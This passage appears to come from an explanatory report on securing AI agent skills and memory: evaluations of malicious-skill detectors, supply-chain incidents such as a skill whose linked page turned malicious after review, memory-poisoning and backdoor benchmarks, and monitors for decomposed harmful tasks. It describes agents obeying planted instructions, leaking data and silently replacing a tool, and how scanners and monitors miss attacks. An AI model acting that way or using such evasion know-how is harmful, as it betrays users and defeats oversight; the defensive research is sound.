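The best detector overall was skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Skill-vetter is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review. The best detector in use on a hub, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, missed fewer malicious skills but flagged almost three times as many harmless ones.

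A more expensive model did not necessarily help. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter cost about 50 cents per skill instead of about a tenth of a cent. It missed 5.4% of malicious skills, slightly fewer than with the cheaper model, but flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones.

The detectors also did worse on skills from real hubs than on constructed ones. In one of the real datasets, earlier researchers had labelled all 34 harmless skills malicious, so these were unusually hard to judge. When Yang and colleagues ran the detectors three times on that dataset with Qwen3.6, skill-vetter changed its verdict on 33.3% of the skills and AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3%. The detectors' overall scores varied much less because the changes partly cancelled out. A single verdict on a borderline skill is therefore weak evidence, even from a detector that scores well overall.

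### Why detectors make mistakes

Most false alarms came from treating a sensitive action as a malicious one. Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings that led detectors to block harmless skills. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys, settings or an application's own data. Almost half of that group involved normal contact with a service. For example, a detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the company that had issued it. Other false alarms came from code that was insecure but not malicious, ordinary software installation, and harmless text that matched a keyword.

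Rule-based scanners mostly missed harmful content because they didn't detect it. Among detectors that use a language model, 64% to 90% of misses, depending on the detector, happened because the detector made a correct finding but rated it as too minor or classified it as harmless or out of scope. This accounted for 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models.

A detector could make either mistake with the spreadsheet skill. If it treated every upload as theft, it would also block a payroll clerk from sending a file to the pension provider. But it would allow the theft if it accepted "validation" as an explanation for the upload, even if its report mentioned that upload.

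Yang and colleagues then added two sets of instructions to skill-vetter, one against dismissing attacks it had already identified and one for distinguishing legitimate operations from attacks. When they tested the new version on skills they had not used before, F1 rose in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model, by up to 22.7 percentage points. With GPT-5.4 on one dataset, the average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9 among 150 harmless skills, and misses fell from 11 to 6 among 150 malicious ones.

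The exception was Qwen3.6 on a benchmark not used in the earlier analysis. The original skill-vetter missed an average of 109 of the benchmark's 154 malicious skills, and the improved version missed 114. The same model had missed only 7.0% in the main test.

Gandhi and colleagues reduced false alarms differently, by having a second model check each finding. The second model had to quote evidence from the skill's files that the behaviour was real, that outside content could influence it, and that the result exceeded what the user had authorised. This cut the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%, and the scanner still caught 96.0% of the unsafe skills. The condition about outside content suits their main target, honest skills that an attacker could exploit, but it would suit the spreadsheet skill less well because that skill's author chose the address.

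### When malicious skills are rare

Malicious skills made up 60% of the skills in the November test, but they are far rarer on hubs. Of the 98,380 skills in the search described earlier, Yang and colleagues confirmed 95 as malicious. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that a detector catches, and f its false-positive rate, then the share of its alarms that are right is:

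pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

For skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, r = 0.93 and f = 0.063. Among 100,000 skills with the same share of malicious ones as the search, the results would be:

| | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | about 97 | about 90 | about 7 |
| Harmless | about 99,900 | about 6,300 | about 93,600 |

An alarm would be informative, because it would raise the chance that a skill is malicious from about 0.1% to about 1.4%. But a hub that removed every flagged skill would remove about 70 harmless ones for each malicious one. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one in 1,100 harmless skills.

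The error rates in this calculation come from test sets, and a detector may do better or worse on a real hub. The calculation also uses a minimum count of malicious skills. If 1% of skills were malicious, about 13% of the alarms would be correct.

False alarms already seem to be common on ClawHub. Yang and colleagues collected skillspector's reports on about 84,600 ClawHub skills, and 45.8% of the skills had a warning against installation. Even if 1% of the skills were malicious and skillspector flagged them all, about 98% of the warnings would be for skills that were not malicious. Some of these skills may have real security weaknesses, but users who see the warning on nearly half of all skills have little reason to take it seriously.

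### SkillScreen

One response is to accept many alarms so as to miss very little, and leave the final decision to people. Huang, Quan and colleagues designed a small model for this first stage, which they describe in *SkillScreen* (2026). It reads a skill's instructions together with a fixed sentence stating that the skill is malicious. The model then gives three numbers, for how strongly the text contradicts the sentence (zc), supports it (ze) or does neither (zn). The skill's score is:

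s = exp(ze) / (exp(zc) + exp(ze) + exp(zn))

The score lies between 0 and 1, and a hub can choose the threshold above which a person reviews the skill. Huang and colleagues trained the model on 6,814 labelled skills. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 95.6% of malicious skills from attack families absent from its training data, and flagged 3.3% of harmless skills. At a threshold low enough to catch 99%, it flagged 22.6% of harmless skills.

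SkillScreen did much worse on skills from unfamiliar collections. At the same threshold of 0.5, it caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 36.0% of the harmless ones. One of these collections paired each malicious skill with a harmless version that differed only in its commands. SkillScreen flagged all 90 malicious skills and all 90 harmless versions. GPT-5.5, used as a general-purpose judge, flagged none of the harmless versions.

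That result matters for taught procedures, because the payroll clerk's skill and the thief's could differ only in an address. A model that has learned what malicious skills usually look like may be unable to tell them apart. SkillScreen also reads only the main instruction file, so it cannot check what a bundled script does.

Huang and colleagues describe their model as a triage stage when it is set to catch 99% of malicious skills, because most of its alarms would be false. They calculate that 34% of the alarms would be correct if one skill in ten were malicious, and 4.5% if one in a hundred were.

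### Looking where the model's attention goes

A hub can also choose to raise fewer alarms at the risk of missing more malicious skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a method that makes this trade-off, called Locate-and-Judge. It uses a language model's attention weights, which measure how much each piece of text influences the model's processing of other text. The researchers reasoned that an agent must attend to an instruction in order to follow it.

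Their method splits a skill into short passages, such as paragraphs and list items. A small model reads the whole skill, and the method keeps the five passages that receive the most attention from that model. A larger model then judges these five, each with a little surrounding text. The researchers set the threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms on the calibration skills.

In the laboratory test, the method caught 11 of 21 malicious skills (52.4%) and flagged none of 120 harmless ones. A sample of 120 is too small to establish that false alarms are rare enough for a hub, because a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 120.

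The researchers therefore also scanned 134,934 skills from three hubs, at an estimated cost of $34. Two reviewers examined 359 skills that had been flagged either by Locate-and-Judge or by the same larger model reading the full text. They reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive security tool, not an attack on the user | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

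Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, which compares the 131 malicious skills with the 27 false alarms and leaves out the other two groups. Malicious skills made up 36% of the 359 skills the reviewers had to examine. That is still far better than 1.4%, and the workload is manageable.

Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 hid their purpose behind a legitimate function. Locate-and-Judge caught 68 of these, while the larger model caught 37 when it read each skill in full. A few harmful lines may be easier to judge without pages of harmless documentation around them. But at least one of the two methods had flagged each of these 82 skills, so the number that both missed is unknown.

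One of the hidden skills was close to a harmful procedure made of ordinary steps. Its stated purpose was to prepare a software project for deployment. It gathered the configuration files, which contained passwords and keys, and uploaded them to a location described as shared team storage. Packaging and uploading files is a normal part of deployment, so the harm depended on what the files contained and who controlled the storage.

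Locate-and-Judge examines every skill separately. It might also struggle when no single passage is harmful, because the larger model never receives the complete procedure.

### Tracing data through instructions and code

Zhao and colleagues built a tool that deals with the whole procedure. A language model first translates the written instructions into a simple program that can use only a short list of operations, such as reading a file or sending data. For the spreadsheet skill, the program would look roughly like this:

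- v = read_file(spreadsheet)
- http_post(outside address, v)

The tool analyses any bundled scripts in the same way and combines everything into one graph showing where each piece of data comes from and where it goes. In this example, the graph would show that the address receives the entire file, not just the summary.

Each piece of data has a trust level and a sensitivity level, which runs from 0 (public) to 4 (secret). When the skill combines two pieces, the result takes the higher sensitivity, so a table that mixes payroll figures with published rainfall data is as sensitive as the payroll. The tool then applies fixed rules. One of them reports a possible leak if a step sends out data v with:

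sensitivity(v) ≥ 3

The language model translates the instructions but mostly does not decide whether the skill is dangerous. The translation seems dependable, since five models each correctly translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 instruction steps from real skills.

On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the tool had an average recall of 95.2% and a precision of 80.2%, so it flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless skills. It consistently detected the presentation skill with the "backup" step.

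On ClawHub, a real skill hub, the tool flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills, and reviewers confirmed 627 of these, about one in four, as malicious. The tool flagged under 3% of the skills that were not confirmed as malicious, a far lower false-positive rate than in the test. This may be because the test included many harmless skills that look dangerous. The confirmed share would have been much lower without two publishers who had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills between them.

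The tool can recognise a standard location for passwords as sensitive, but it cannot assess the spreadsheet in advance because the user chooses the file only when the spreadsheet skill runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may overlook sensitive data in a file with an uninformative name.

The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues handles this uncertainty more explicitly when it analyses scripts. It treats the confidentiality of an ordinary file as unknown, and if a script sends such a file out, it records disclosure as unresolved. That result would also be right for the spreadsheet skill, because its text can't show whether the recipient is entitled to the data.

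### Trying the skill in a sandbox

A reviewer can also run a skill on invented data before anyone uses it on real files. In Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, an agent tried out each skill in an isolated environment for up to five minutes. It carried out safe steps and skipped dangerous ones, but recorded what the skill had asked for. A second set of models then judged the skill. The researchers varied the evidence that these models received about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

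| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the skill | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Text and rule-based findings | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Text and trial run | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The trial run helped most, and it reduced both kinds of error. However, Claude Opus 4.8 performed the trial, while a Qwen model was the final judge. Claude read the instructions and decided which actions were too dangerous to perform, so some of the improvement may come from a different model's second opinion rather than from the run itself.

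*SkillSentry* (2026) describes a tool that makes a trial more informative by running the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the skill and once without it. The tool then checks whether the skill caused an effect beyond its advertised purpose. An agent without the spreadsheet skill would probably only summarise the file, whereas an agent with the skill would also send it to an outside address, so the comparison would show that the skill caused the transfer.

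Trial runs may also hold up better against attackers who adapt. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) reports a test with 20 malicious skills that changed over several rounds to avoid detection. Detectors that only read the files largely failed after one or two rounds, while the trial-run method caught 19 or 20 in every round.

A trial covers only the tasks the tester thinks to try, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a clean run does not prove a skill harmless. An invented spreadsheet also contains no real salaries, and the tester cannot learn from the trial who runs the outside address.

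### Checking the whole installed set

None of these checks would catch a leak in which one skill reads the spreadsheet and another, by a different author, uploads files for validation. A reviewer has to consider the new skill together with those already installed.

Wang and colleagues, whose SkillReact scanner counted risky pairs, propose a check for the moment of installation. Let S be the installed skills, s the new one and F a forbidden combination of capabilities. The check raises an alarm if:

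F ⊆ Cap(S ∪ {s}) and F ⊄ Cap(S)

The new skill must therefore complete a combination that the installed skills did not already have. On a collection of 1,520 skills, the check took less than a millisecond per installation. But many users already have one skill that reads files and another that sends data, so the spreadsheet skill would add no new combination for them. The check can therefore only supplement a review of the skill itself. Any mistakes in the list of what each skill can do would also affect its results.

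Gandhi and colleagues look for evidence that data would actually pass between the skills. Their scanner draws a graph of links, such as a file that one skill writes and another reads. A verifying model then has to find evidence that:

- the first skill produces the data
- the next skill uses that kind of data
- the agent can pass it on without the user choosing it
- the final action exceeds what the user authorised

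Fixed rules alone found 146 of 267 risky sets (54.7%) in a benchmark, with no false alarms. When a language model suggested further links, the scanner found 99.2% of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 7.0% of the safe ones. Adding the verifying model reduced false alarms to 2.4% but lowered detection to 95.4%. The benchmark used constructed examples, and the same scanner confirmed only two harmful combinations among popular real skills.

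### What the user can check

The user may know the facts that the automatic checks lack, such as what the spreadsheet holds and who runs the validation service.

Reviewers are best placed to detect a problem when they recorded the task themselves. If they read the steps in a draft, they have a good chance of noticing an upload that was not in the demonstration. A colleague who installs the skill has to judge the upload from its description. A user may also have installed skills from several authors at different times. Gandhi and colleagues assume that such users have not reviewed the skills together, and that approving each skill does not authorise every transfer of data between them. These assumptions are sensible for a security tool, but they are not measurements of what users do.

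An automatic reviewer could make the user's task easier by asking about a specific action the user can check, such as sending the complete spreadsheet to a named outside company. A general warning that a skill may be dangerous adds little if nearly half of all skills carry it. The detector studies do not measure how often users would make the right decision after seeing such a specific notice.

### Review compared with monitoring

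Defenders would also like to know how many harmful procedures a separate run-time monitor would catch after a reviewer missed them, but no published study appears to have tested both on the same taught procedures.

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing review before use with monitoring during use. Its benchmark contains 91 tasks in which the user makes an ordinary request and an installed skill adds something harmful, and 50 harmless tasks. The researchers scanned the malicious skills in advance and had agents carry out the tasks. Agents often completed the user's task and treated the harmful side effects as a normal part of the workflow. But the study compares scanners with the agent's own caution, and an agent busy with a task may overlook things that a separate monitor would catch.

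## What if a procedure changes after review, or is never reviewed?

Reviewers approve the text they read, but the agent may later follow different instructions. The procedure may send the agent to a web page whose owner rewrites it after the review. The author may replace the approved version with a new one. Or the agent may save lessons from its own past runs to memory, which nobody approves. Fixing the version and repeating the review work fairly well against new versions, and limiting what the agent fetches helps with changing pages. Memory is harder to control because agents write to it constantly, and a planted memory can look exactly like a genuine one.

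### A safe skill that linked to a changing page

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that a skill that relies on an outside page can change after review. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR published a skill that claimed to build web pages with one of Google's design tools. The skill sent the agent to a page on a site AIR controlled for the setup steps instead of including them. At first, the link led to the tool's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless by design and only sent AIR the user's email address.

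AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of them. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and AIR had a commercial reason to stress the danger because it was preparing to launch a managed marketplace for skills. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the 26,000 figure to AIR. The weakness is better established, because the scanners examined only the submitted files. The money-radar skill described earlier had the same weakness, since it fetched its recommendations from a website.

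*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, warns that an unmodified skill can behave in unintended ways when tools, data formats or outside services change, and that attackers can cause such changes. It finds that current systems mostly lack a way to detect this. In the spreadsheet skill described earlier, an honest company might run the validation service when the reviewer checks it, then sell the service's address to someone else a year later.

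The simplest defence is to copy the outside instructions into the skill, where a reviewer can read them and the website's owner can't alter them, though the copy may go out of date. If the agent has to read a live page, the agent's operator can restrict it to approved sites and have it treat the page as information, not commands. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* tells reviewers to confirm that outside addresses lead to the expected domains. That check could have exposed AIR's skill, because the site didn't belong to Google, but it wouldn't help if an attacker altered a page on a trusted site. The Hacker News also recommends giving agents as little access as possible, which limits the damage a changed page can do.

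### Cloned skills that later became malicious

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a campaign that relied on new versions. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives this timeline:

- On 2 July, the attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name.
- By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by the company Vercel. The skill files were still identical to the originals.
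- On 11 July, the attacker added malicious installation instructions. The skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list that day.
- On 2 August, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

The malware searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. It was available through the skills for about three weeks. The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Other researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within one hour, which suggests that defenders watched PyPI much more closely than the skill registry.

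Zenity Labs reports more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. This is the sum of the registry's public counters, which don't count unique users. Many of the skills referred to one another and came from the same repository, so one person could account for several installs. Some installs also date from before 11 July, while the skill files were still clean. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the malware affected.

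The company's press release, Zenity (2026), reports from its wider research that more than 30% of the dangerous skills it identified used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run malware, and that one malicious skill had over 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. That skill can't be one of the Paperclip copies, which existed for only a month. These are Zenity's own figures, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that the company sells agent security. The Next Web also warns that removing a skill from a registry does not remove it from machines where it is already installed.

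The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The attacker put the malicious instructions in a separate setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install the tool. A reviewer who checked only the main file of the new version would have missed the instructions.

### Fixed versions and repeated review

An organisation can stop a new version from replacing an approved one by fixing the version its agents use. It can then confirm that the files are unchanged with a checksum, a short code computed from their contents. If H is the function that computes the code, the agent should load a skill only if:

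H(files to be loaded) = H(files reviewed)

If the function is well designed, any change to the files almost certainly changes the code. A checksum of the whole Paperclip folder from 5 July would no longer have matched on 11 July. But AIR's skill would have passed this test, because AIR changed the web page and not the skill. A checksum also doesn't protect someone who first approved the Paperclip copies after 11 July without noticing the malware.

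Anthropic recommends both measures and advises organisations to treat each update as a new deployment that needs a full security review. It also warns that API requests that don't specify a version use the latest one, so anyone in a workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the agents run. Anthropic's automatic scan does not cover uploads through the API or skills an organisation already had when it turned scanning on.

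Repeated review takes work, though perhaps less than expected, because many skills have not been updated. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 43% of the skills it studied had released a new version. In a study of software-engineering skills on ClawHub, *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most had only one version, while 12 had more than 20. Some of the frequent releases contained no substantive changes.

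When a skill changes, a reviewer might start with new commands and file locations. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that revisions mostly change a skill's rules, and that an added rule changes an agent's behaviour mainly when it names a command or path that the old version didn't mention. The reviewer also needs to read the old steps, because a new step might look harmless by itself. Suppose the first version of the spreadsheet skill reads and summarises the file, and the second adds an upload for validation. Only the old steps show that the upload sends the whole spreadsheet.

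Waiting for review can also delay security fixes. The delay may do little harm on average, because authors rarely repair skills after publication, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that changes meant to improve security rarely reduced the observable risk. An organisation would still want a quick way to review urgent fixes.

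The agent itself can also change a skill. Zenity found one skill that deleted Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and took its place without telling the user. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should never edit a skill it has loaded without a person's approval. The system would record checksums from before and after each edit, and the changed skill would need a new check before the next session. This rule covers only skills, but an agent can also change its own future behaviour by writing to its memory.

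### How a planted memory lasts

Current products let agents save preferences and lessons without asking for approval. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its working text.

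Their benchmark, published in November 2026, divides an agent's work into sessions, each with one task. Before session t, the memory system selects some stored material c<sub>t</sub> to help with the user's request x<sub>t</sub>. After the session, it updates the memory M using the record of what happened, τ<sub>t</sub>:

- Retrieve: c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)
- Write: M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

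The functions ρ and U differ between memory systems. For example, some systems extract short facts, while others keep long notes or build a network of related entries.

The researchers built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. They planted a malicious instruction in one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The attacker's goals included making the agent transfer $10 to a particular account and recommend a particular hotel. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems when all tasks came from one area:

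| Memory system | Planted text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the harmful act | Runs with any later harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

When the researchers adapted the planted text to each memory system, the share of runs with a later harmful act rose to between 30% and 71%.

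A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 89.8% of later tasks, and the agent obeyed it in 23.4% of those, so about 21% of later tasks included a harmful act. Graphiti retrieved it in 33.4% of later tasks, and the agent obeyed it in 23.2% of those, so about 8% included a harmful act. The agent obeyed the retrieved text about equally often with both systems, so Graphiti's lower rate came from retrieving it less often. In one run, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word but left it out of the facts it gave the agent. Someone who inspects only what a memory system stores could therefore misjudge the risk.

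Planted instructions can remain effective for a long time. In sequences that mixed the four areas, harmful acts became less common in four of the systems as more sessions passed after the original one. With Letta, they still occurred in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Filling the memory beforehand with about 50 ordinary conversations reduced the share of runs with later harm from 37.9% to zero for Letta, but only from 60.5% to 45.2% for Memora.

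The instructions also spread. With the original planted text, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved it included entries that the memory system had created or rewritten after the first session, so deleting the original entry might leave copies behind.

These experiments tested a planted, explicit instruction to do something the user had not asked for. They show how long such an instruction can last, but they don't measure how often an agent would assemble a harmful procedure from lessons that each look harmless.

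### Attacks within a single run

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) compares attacks on an agent's memory with attacks on its planning and tools. It tests seven backdoor attacks, in which harmful behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears, on agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web or make driving decisions.

Attacks on memory had the highest average success rate in four of the five model families. For GPT models, the averages were 78.0% for memory, 60.3% for tools and 43.6% for planning. The paper calls these figures "trigger persistence", but they are average attack success rates within single runs and don't show whether the harm would return in a later session. Memory here mostly means a document store that the attacker has tampered with, not lessons the agent wrote itself.

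The agents often kept doing their ordinary work well. In one attack on GPT-4o-mini's coding tasks, the harmful behaviour occurred in 98.0% of cases, while the model's accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 56.7%. This is a concern for agents that turn their own experience into reusable skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes systems that test such skills before keeping them, but notes that passing may only mean a skill runs without immediate failure. A skill that does its job and also leaks data could pass such a test.

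Feng, Li and colleagues tested only one method of detecting the attacks, which looks for unusual probabilities in the words a model produces. They found only small, inconsistent differences, even when the attack succeeded.

### What memory defences achieve and cost

MemoryDojo does not test any defences, but other studies do. Checking the text of each new memory seems to be a weak defence against false facts. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements the researchers planted. Ranking memories by the trustworthiness of their source did not measurably help either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that planted memories like these look like valid facts, policies or past experiences, so there is no suspicious command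 to find. It recommends narrow rules about what an agent may store, a record of each memory's source, and monitoring of stored entries.

A record of the source works much better if the system enforces it. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, gave six models 60 sessions of simulated office work, with details such as suppliers' bank accounts arriving from the user or from outside documents. Each model faced 150 planted items. In one condition, the model could see whether each memory came from a trusted source. In another, the system also prevented untrusted memories from starting an action and asked the user before it used an untrusted detail in one. Attack success rates were:

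| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough to stop the attacks on four models, but not on Llama or Terra. The few attacks that succeeded despite enforcement all relied on approval from the simulated user, who approved one in ten bad requests. When the simulated user approved half of them, the attack success rate for Llama rose to 15%.

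Enforcement also made the agents less independent. With no attacker present, each model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without a defence. Most of the difference came from legitimate details in outside documents, such as a supplier's real change of bank account. The user had to confirm each detail once, and the system then treated it as the user's own statement. Showing labels without enforcing them could lower the rate further. Gemini's fell from 100% to 70%, partly because the system merged trusted and untrusted entries and then treated the user's own answers as untrusted.

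*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also ties a memory's authority to its origin. In its tests on eight models, no attack succeeded and the agents completed all the legitimate tasks. Each check took about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for a language model to judge the text. However, as Motwani points out, this design also asks the user to confirm some actions once, so completing every task can still take extra effort from the user. Neither study establishes how well the defences would work against real people or, in Motwani's case, against attackers who adapt.

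*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured only the side effects of four defences, using ordinary conversations with no attacks. None measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together added 4.5% to the amount of text the models processed. One defence, in which a model judged each memory just before use, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found good reason for only two of 50 sampled removals. The source check never blocked anything because the test treated every message as coming from the user.

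### Should a memory count as teaching?

An agent that turns past experience into a stored skill has taught itself a procedure. The result is a file of steps that a reviewer can check like any other skill, and there is little reason to exempt it from review just because an agent wrote it.

Individual memories are a harder case. "Forward outgoing invoices to this address" would count as a step in a skill file, and it has the same effect in memory. If memory is exempt from review, an attacker who can't get a malicious skill approved may be able to plant the same step in memory through an email. But the systems in MemoryDojo update their memory after every session, so requiring the user to approve every entry would mean a request after almost every task. Motwani cites field studies in which people often clicked through security warnings.

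Reviewing only memories worded as instructions would miss too much, because memories worded as facts can also change what an agent does. A stored bank account number, for example, determines where a payment goes. In Motwani's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without a defence never carried out a planted standing instruction, but it used a false value for a missing detail in 86% of cases.

It makes more sense to treat a memory as teaching if it did not come from the user and an action with real consequences would depend on it. The system can delay the check until the agent first needs the memory for such an action, as Motwani's enforced version does. The user then answers a specific question, such as whether to pay an account number that came from a particular email, instead of reviewing notes that may never matter.

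This approach depends on knowing where a memory came from, which is hard for lessons an agent draws from its own work. In Motwani's system, anything the agent writes after reading an outside document in the same session counts as untrusted. An agent that reads email all day might produce hardly any trusted lessons and have to ask about many of the rest.

Like skills, memories can also become harmful in combination. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a benchmark called MemPoison, in which filters accepted entries that did harm only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them. A check on each new entry would miss these combinations. A check before the agent acts has a better chance of catching them, provided it covers all the memories the agent is about to use, not just the one that supplied the final detail.

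## What can a monitor detect while the procedure runs?

In published tests, monitors that read everything an agent has done so far in a run catch most harmful sequences, including many in which no single step looks wrong. But they often flag a run well before anything harmful happens, and at the settings tested they also interrupt some legitimate work. Harm that builds up over several runs or accounts can go undetected, because each run may look ordinary.

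The spreadsheet skill described earlier reads a file, summarises it and uploads it for "validation". When the agent is about to upload, a monitor that checks one step at a time has access to a file name and an address. A monitor that checks the whole run so far can also detect that the file is the user's original spreadsheet and that the user asked only for a summary. A monitor that compares many runs might detect that unrelated users' agents are all sending files to the same address.

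### What a memory of the run adds

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the last step looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

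Their monitor keeps a record of where the contents of each file came from. If the agent writes a file z after reading the inputs z1 to zk, the record L(z) includes the origins of every input:

L(z) ⊇ L(z1) ∪ L(z2) ∪ … ∪ L(zk)

The record keeps these connections even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original restriction. It then returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

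The researchers tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. In 40 of these cases the action itself gave the violation away, and the monitor detected 38. In the other 80, only the earlier steps revealed it. The table shows how many of those 80 the monitor detected, including when the researchers removed parts of it, and how many of 120 harmless actions it wrongly flagged:

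| Version of the monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 |
| Without the record of origins | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 |
| With incomplete records of the run | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 |

Memory made the largest difference. The cases were scripted variants of 24 attacks, so the totals overstate their variety, but the gap between 16 and 69 is too large to dismiss.

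The user's restriction also mattered a great deal, which could be a problem for taught procedures. Someone who installs a summarising skill and says "summarise this file" has not said that the file must stay on the computer, so the monitor would have to infer that restriction or the employer would have to supply one.

### DecomposedHarm

Other researchers have asked whether a language model can act as the monitor without a formal record of files. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) describes an early test in which splitting 50 harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. DecompBench showed a similar kind of drop. Leading models acting as monitors distinguished malicious from harmless sequences with up to 86% accuracy, but they did much worse when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks. Combining several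 monitors did not reliably help, and more capable models were not necessarily better monitors.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (ICLR 2026) gives a far more optimistic assessment. It introduces DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

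The researchers call guarding against these attacks "surprisingly easy". They propose using a small model with a carefully written prompt to assess each new request together with all the earlier ones. This monitor had a defence success rate of 93% and outperformed both Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier, and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random tasks and used automated attacks against it.

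Low cost matters because a monitor of this kind keeps rereading the same text. In a run of n messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads this many messages in total:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

For a run of 30 messages the total is 465, compared with 30 for a monitor that reads each message once.

The 93% figure gives little information about when the monitor flags a procedure. Pramod and colleagues explain that a monitor gets credit on DecomposedHarm for any flag up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged the first request would get full credit, even if the agent had done nothing wrong yet. In a real office, that monitor would stop the agent during ordinary work.

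### The harm window

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark that also measures when a monitor raises the alarm. They took the 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm and had the language model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate the tools. They made a second version of each harmful run with harmless requests mixed in.

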